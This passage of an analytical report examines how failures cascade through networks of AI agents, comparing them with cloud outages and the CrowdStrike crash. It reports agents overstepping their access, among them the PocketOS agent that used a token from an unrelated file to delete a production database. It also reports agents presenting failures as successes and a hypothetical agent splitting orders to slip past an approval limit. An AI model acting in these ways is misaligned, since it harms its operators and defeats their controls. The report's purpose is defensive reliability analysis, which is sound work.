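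Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted jobs. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked a quarter of applicants at random. Part of the increase is justified because some applicants really were a poor fit, but it also means that an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another model to correct the error.

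*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower accuracy, because it also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones.

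The usual formula for how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of language models as judges whose title reports "nine judges, two effective votes". If that study counts votes in the usual way, the correlation was about 0.44. With that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 votes. A check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, such as comparing an order with the stock database, is likely to add more than another model.

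### Which experiments used real tools

Newer models have since surpassed all the models in this table.

| Study | Models | What the agents worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 | varied by framework |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | available by mid-2025 | multiple-choice questions and résumés |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | tools such as web search, files and a command line |
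| Shapira and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | real email, chat and a command line |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B | text only |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 | questions and supporting documents |

Better models should make the chain of five agents safer. If each agent were right 99% of the time, 95% of orders would be correct without any checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that checking would improve less, because more accurate models share more of their remaining errors.

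An agent with tools can check a claim against a file or a database, while an agent that only talks has to judge how plausible the claim sounds. Xie and colleagues found high rates of adoption for claims passed through messages, so those rates may overstate how far claims spread among agents that look things up. But an agent with tools can also act on a false claim before anyone corrects it. Wu and colleagues recorded such actions, but only for one handover at a time, and Shapira and colleagues studied only six agents.

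## Which cascade mechanisms apply to interconnected agents

Agents meet the conditions for most of the mechanisms behind the cloud outages, but the evidence that groups of agents fail in these ways is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. Both experiments and incidents show agents reporting failures as successes. The case for load redistribution rests on little more than a plausible argument.

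| Mechanism | Clearest cloud case | Condition it needs | Do agents meet it? | Evidence with agents | Does the usual defence transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| retry storm | DynamoDB, 2015 | retries keep a service too busy to do useful work | partly, mostly through the client software beneath them | experiment on a model server | yes, if the limit sits in front of the shared service |
| hidden dependency | Amazon's Virginia region, October 2025 | one system relies on another without its operators knowing | yes, and agents can create new ones during a task | incidents (PocketOS, the message board OpenAI's agents used) | partly: maps miss these routes, but narrow permissions can block them |
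| automation loop | load balancer health checks, October 2025 | an action changes the signal that prompts the next action | yes, if agents respond to one another or to their own changes | experiments in which people set up the loop | yes: caps on actions and an off switch |
| load redistribution | Microsoft 365, November 2026 | the remaining parts have too little spare capacity | probably, when agents switch to other tools or models | argument only | yes: reject the excess |
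| correlated failure | Cloudflare, November 2025 | many parts share an input or a flaw | yes, because many agents share a model | experiments on shared wrong answers | partly: staged rollout transfers, but mixing models helps less than one might hope |
| silent failure | Cloudflare, February 2026 | a wrong result looks normal | yes | experiments and an incident (Replit) | partly: simple checks against data work where such data exist |

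### Loops and shifted load

Loops between automated programs are older than language models. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon's marketplace kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives this as a harmless example and the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as a serious one. The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it.

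Those programs followed narrow strategies, so they are weak evidence about agents that can question what they are doing. A language model would probably notice that $24 million is too much for a textbook, but it might miss a slower loop. *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide from the security company Adversa AI, gives an invented example. One agent raises the price when stock is low, and another orders less stock when the price is high because it assumes demand has fallen. After one small misreading of the stock level, the price triples in ten rounds. Two ordinary rules are enough to produce this loop, and each step looks reasonable to the agent that takes it. A cap on the total price rise in a week would stop the loop regardless of what either agent concluded.

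Load could move between language models much as it moved between Microsoft's gateways. When one of Copilot's models had trouble in August 2026, some requests went to a different model and succeeded because that model had spare capacity. Suppose three equally large providers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails. If all its work moves to the other two, their load rises to 105%. If they had started at 60%, it would rise only to 90%. No public incident or experiment shows agents overloading a second provider in this way. A provider can protect itself as it does against other traffic, by rejecting excess requests.

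### Slow and expensive calls

Agents take longer between attempts than ordinary clients, because the model has to process each error before it chooses the next call. If a service immediately rejected every request, a thousand ordinary clients that each retried ten times a second would send it 10,000 requests a second, while a thousand agents that each took five seconds between attempts would send 200. Agents' own decisions to retry are therefore less likely to overload a service than badly written client code is.

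Automatic retries in client libraries shrink this advantage. With four attempts per call, the 200 requests become 800. In GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026, code in VS Code multiplied token requests tenfold without any decision by a model. Agents can also make several calls at once.

The server that runs the model gets no such relief, because it does the agents' thinking. In *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, Velida draws on a health-data agent he built as a side project to explain that each retry sends the whole conversation back to the model, so ten retries use about ten times as many tokens as one. Zhang and Wang's experiment showed that retries can keep such a server overloaded long after a burst of traffic has ended.

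Cost can limit a retry storm, but only if somebody monitors spending. If each retry resends a 50,000-token conversation at $1 per million tokens, an agent that retries every five seconds costs $36 an hour, and 1,000 such agents cost $36,000 an hour. A company that runs all 1,000 will probably notice. If 1,000 companies run one each, the overloaded service receives the same traffic, but each company pays only $36 an hour and has little reason to check.

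Slowness also helps stabilise the system. An agent normally waits for one result before it takes the next step, so when the model slows down, the agent sends fewer calls to all its tools. This protection disappears if a supervising program starts a replacement for every agent that is late, since the originals may still be running.

### Routes that appear only during a failure

Engineers often map dependencies by recording which programs call which. This map can miss an agent's most dangerous connections, because the agent may use them only after its normal route fails. The agent at PocketOS had no planned connection to the production volume, but it gained access through a token it found in an unrelated file. Ordinary software has hidden dependencies too, such as the one that locked customers out of AWS's Support Center. But that dependency was already in the code, so an engineer could have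 found it beforehand.

Failure drills can reveal some of these routes. Netflix uses Chaos Monkey to cause failures on purpose, and Raghavan and Schneier favor wider use of this practice in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024). A company could turn off an agent's usual tool in a test system and record what the agent tries next. However, the agent may choose differently each time. If it takes a dangerous route in 2% of failures, 50 drills have only about a 64% chance of revealing it. Narrow permissions are safer because they block the route even if nobody has discovered it.

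Agents may also find ways around a control that still works. In a hypothetical case from the Gradient Institute (2025), one agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, and another responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. A limit on total spending would block that route. In real incidents, agents have found routes nobody planned, but no one has measured how often this happens during an outage.

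### Stopping when something looks wrong

Fixed code can also stop, for example when a circuit breaker opens, but only for reasons its programmers foresaw. A language model can flag a problem that nobody thought to check for. If a capable agent had run Cloudflare's clean-up job in February 2026, it might have flagged that a routine list contained more than 4,000 prefixes.

The evidence that agents use this ability is mixed. When a service refused access to Woo and colleagues' agent, the agent reliably stopped calling it only if it received a message that retrying was pointless. The PocketOS agent had a good reason to stop when its credential didn't match, but it looked for another way to continue. Agents that received half a table usually saw no error and carried on.

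Strict obedience can also make agents more vulnerable to bad input. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises MAS-FIRE, a set of experiments that inject 15 types of fault into teams of agents. Under a fault called "blind trust", GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, a gap that the summary attributes to GPT-5's strict compliance. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily better at refusing bad input. Team structure also mattered. Chains in which each agent acted once were very vulnerable, whereas designs in which agents went back over their work scored 79% to 91%. This gives agents more chances to catch an error, but it also creates the circular paths that a loop needs.

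Stopping to ask for help may be sensible for one agent, but it can overload the people who respond if many agents do it at once. Suppose 1,000 agents lose the same tool and each asks a person for help. If ten people are available and each case takes five minutes, the last agent waits more than eight hours. Unless the agents label urgent cases, people won't know which to handle first. When the tool returns, the waiting agents will need to resume at different times, or they will cause a surge like the one that overwhelmed Amazon's lease manager.

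### Competing views of the risk

The security community OWASP (2025) lists cascading failures among the ten most critical risks of AI agents. More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list. According to a passage quoted by Adversa AI, the entry concerns how faults spread and grow rather than where they start. Research on metastable failures similarly emphasizes what sustains a failure more than what triggers it.

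The list reflects expert judgement and does not measure how often such failures happen. OWASP's launch post says these are "not theoretical risks". It gives the Replit deletion as an example of a rogue agent but names no incident for cascading failures. Adversa AI's guide doesn't provide one either, and the first example in its "real-world" section describes a hypothetical company. The guide also claims that ordinary software failures stay localised, which the outages at Google and Cloudflare contradict.

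OWASP approaches the subject from a security perspective, so some of its remedies suit attacks better than accidents. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* mentions signed tool descriptions, lists of approved tools and "kill switches" that can revoke a compromised tool everywhere. A kill switch would be just as useful in an accident, but a signature would not have stopped Cloudflare's faulty bot file in November 2025, because Cloudflare's own systems produced the file and would have signed it.

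Hammond and colleagues are more concerned with how agents change the networks they join. Software agents are easy to copy, act quickly and can connect to many kinds of system, so their networks may be larger, faster and denser than networks of people. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. Its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. It lost roughly 6% per rewrite, similar to the error rate assumed for the shop's chain of five agents. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and some of the styles invited changes, so current models would probably lose much less.

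The report also describes a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. An accidental error is unlikely to spread as efficiently as an image designed to spread.

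Hammond and colleagues' best-supported claim is that an agent can work properly by itself and still contribute to serious harm in a network. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, similarly argue that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough. Tang and colleagues found cloud incidents that support this claim, in which every system did what its own specification required. But Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no chaotic dynamics observed in the frontier AI systems of early 2025. Of their remedies, gradual release of model updates has the strongest support from the cloud outages. Using a variety of models has weaker support because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

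Raghavan and Schneier argue that markets reward fragile systems, because redundancy and caution cost a company money all the time, while others bear most of the cost of a large failure. Modern services also rely on many suppliers, any of which can stop them. If a service needs 50 suppliers and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, the service works only about 95% of the time, which means almost 18 days of outage a year. Their reasoning extends to agents, although their essay is not about them. A company that replaces staff with agents saves money at once. It may not miss those people until the agents fail and it needs someone to do the work by hand.

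*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an essay on Schneier's website that discusses his work, describes a hypothetical worldwide cascade in July 2028. A major internet provider fails, and its customers' agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the surge for an attack and restrict traffic. Companies then switch to their own servers, which raises electricity demand so much that agents at the power utilities impose blackouts, and trading agents add to the disruption.

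The opening of this story has precedents in failovers that spread overload at Microsoft and GitHub, and in a 2015 Google App Engine outage that automatic protection against attacks made worse. The blackouts are harder to believe, because companies' own servers can draw only a limited amount of extra power and some of the work they take over has stopped using power elsewhere. The essay presents the story as fiction, and its proposals do not depend on the details. It suggests that governments fund research into such scenarios, that AI companies test how different models interact, and that agents have a universal ID, which could let an overloaded service such as GitHub slow agents' traffic before people's.

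Many reliability engineers would treat cascades among agents as a familiar problem with known remedies. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* argues that well-designed fallbacks and automatic cutoffs "keep tool failures from becoming agent failures". It suggests blocking a tool after, for example, five timeouts in a row and testing it again 30 seconds later. Velida meets many of OWASP's guidelines with ordinary tools. One line of code gives his agent timeouts, limited retries and a circuit breaker, and a gateway caps its calls at 100 a minute however the model behaves. Even PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, which advertises protection against agent cascades, recommends Google's chapter on cascading failures.

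This view holds up well for overload if engineers apply the limits across all agents together. If 1,000 agents each stop after five timeouts of their own, a failing tool can receive 5,000 calls before the last agent stops. A shared count could block further calls soon after the first five timeouts.

The usual methods work less well when a call changes something or returns a wrong answer. AWS recommends retries that handle temporary errors without the agent noticing, but in Li's experiments such retries made duplicate actions more common. A circuit breaker would not have helped PocketOS either, because the API accepted the deletion and carried it out. Microsoft writes in a post about OWASP's list that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

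ACM's *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices* (2026), a notice for a talk by Sibasis Padhi, recommends retry budgets, backoff and deadlines for systems that include agents. A reader asked below the notice whether failures in AI components need separate retry rules, because they are often silent, lasting and expensive to repeat. The experiments suggest they do. A retry rule for agents has to depend on whether the error is temporary, whether the action may already have happened and whether the request carries an idempotency key. Velida also thinks teams of agents in production need an independent program to check their plans before they act, though his own project lacks one. Agents therefore need ordinary reliability engineering, which is enough for some of their failures but largely doesn't cover wrong data and unplanned actions.

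### The CrowdStrike outage as a benchmark

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Raghavan and Schneier, airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and the outage also disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call systems. Layton cites a cyber insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses for Fortune 500 companies alone. Health care and banking together lost nearly $3 billion, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

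This was a correlated failure without a feedback loop among the computers. Each one crashed because of the update it received, and would have crashed even if no other computer had. A fault in a popular language model could reach agents in the same way if its provider changed the model for all customers at once.

Raghavan and Schneier argue that CrowdStrike should have sent the update to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone. At 1%, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers. They say such a rollout can take months for critical software, but a fault this obvious would probably have shown up within an hour. A language model that has become slightly more dangerous is harder to catch. If an update leads to one destructive action in every 100,000 tasks, an early stage of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it.

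Bassill explains that repairs were slow because the computers crashed before they could connect to a network, so a remote fix could not reach them. At 15 minutes per computer, repairing 8.5 million computers would take 2.1 million hours of work, or nearly three working days for each of 100,000 technicians.

Some companies recovered much faster than others. By the following Monday, disruption at other major US airlines had largely ended, but Delta Air Lines still expected to need another couple of days, according to a Reuters report quoted in Pixel Envy's *CrowdStrike Fallout*. Delta cancelled some 5,000 flights and hired a lawyer to recover $500 million from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The faulty update was the same for everyone, so the airlines' own systems and preparations probably explain much of the difference.

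Operators could probably restart agents faster than technicians repaired those computers, because most agents run on servers that people can control remotely. Cleaning up after the agents could take longer, because an agent with a faulty model may keep changing records and placing orders until someone notices, while a crashed computer does nothing.

Market concentration makes outages of this size possible. Just Security notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that having more vendors could make failures more frequent, which is true but incomplete. If ten security companies each protected a tenth of the computers and failed as often as CrowdStrike, there would be ten times as many outages, each a tenth as large. Total downtime would be unchanged, but passengers could switch to an airline that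 was still flying, and patients to another hospital. This benefit requires the ten companies to fail separately. Geer (2024) similarly argues in *It Is Time to Act* that redundancy makes random faults less likely to become global. A flaw in a language model may not be random in this sense, because competing models can share it.

### What could turn an outage into a catastrophe

An outage of agents is much more dangerous if people can no longer do the work themselves. When PocketOS lost its bookings, its founder helped customers rebuild them from emails and payment records, which was possible because the business was small. Suppose a larger company's agents handle 10,000 requests a day, and its remaining staff can handle only 1,000. A one-day outage leaves 9,000 requests waiting. If the agents can process 12,000 a day once they return, clearing the backlog takes four and a half days, only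 half a day less than it would with no staff.

Staff help most by choosing the thousand most urgent cases, such as urgent prescriptions, and leaving those that can wait a week, such as refunds. To find the urgent cases, they need records they can read without the agents and recent practice at the work. Some services can't go even a few hours without a fallback. For example, fifteen hotel guests were injured when the Microsoft outage blocked chlorine alerts.

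Companies may not pay to maintain a manual fallback. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the market was already correcting itself after the CrowdStrike outage, since CrowdStrike's shares lost a quarter of their value. Raghavan and Schneier reply to arguments of this kind that share prices recover and that insurance softens the losses. Neither side gives evidence about manual fallback, and the lack of it hurts a company's customers at least as much as its shareholders.

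Irreversible actions are the second danger, because repairing the agents does not undo them. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, reports that OpenAI recently set about 10,000 agents to work on one problem. If that many agents each made one change to a live system every ten minutes, they would make 40,000 changes in the 40 minutes that Google needed to stop its June 2025 failure. If each change took effect only after an hour, operators could cancel all of them. That delay would also have been longer than the 50 minutes that Cloudflare's clean-up job ran in February 2026, but not the three hours of bad files the previous November. A delay helps only if someone notices the problem before it ends, and a silent failure could go unnoticed for longer than any practical delay.

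Many actions, such as restarting an overloaded server, can't wait an hour, especially during an emergency. A company therefore has to decide which actions are both hard to undo and safe to postpone, such as deleting a database. Davenport would go further and outlaw large swarms, because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, but the number of agents is a poor guide to the danger. A single agent deleted PocketOS's database, and ten thousand agents that can only do mathematics may be harmless.

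The third danger is that the people making repairs need the system that has failed. In October 2025, AWS engineers had to fix some of their own tools before they could restore DynamoDB, because those tools relied on the broken automation. Microsoft's outage disabled Copilot along with email. Using agents for on-call work could make the dependency fully circular. If a cloud company relies on agents to restart its servers, and the model behind those agents runs on the same servers, the agents couldn't restart the servers after an outage because they would be down too.

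Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so electricity companies prepare for a total blackout by keeping some stations that can start without it and planning the order in which the rest will follow. A cloud company could likewise keep a small set of repair tools that work without a language model, and store the instructions and passwords somewhere that doesn't depend on its own network. A second model from another provider would help if the first were unavailable, but not if both misread the failure in the same way. The company would also need engineers who still know how to do the repairs, which it could test by having them restore an important service once a year with every agent switched off.
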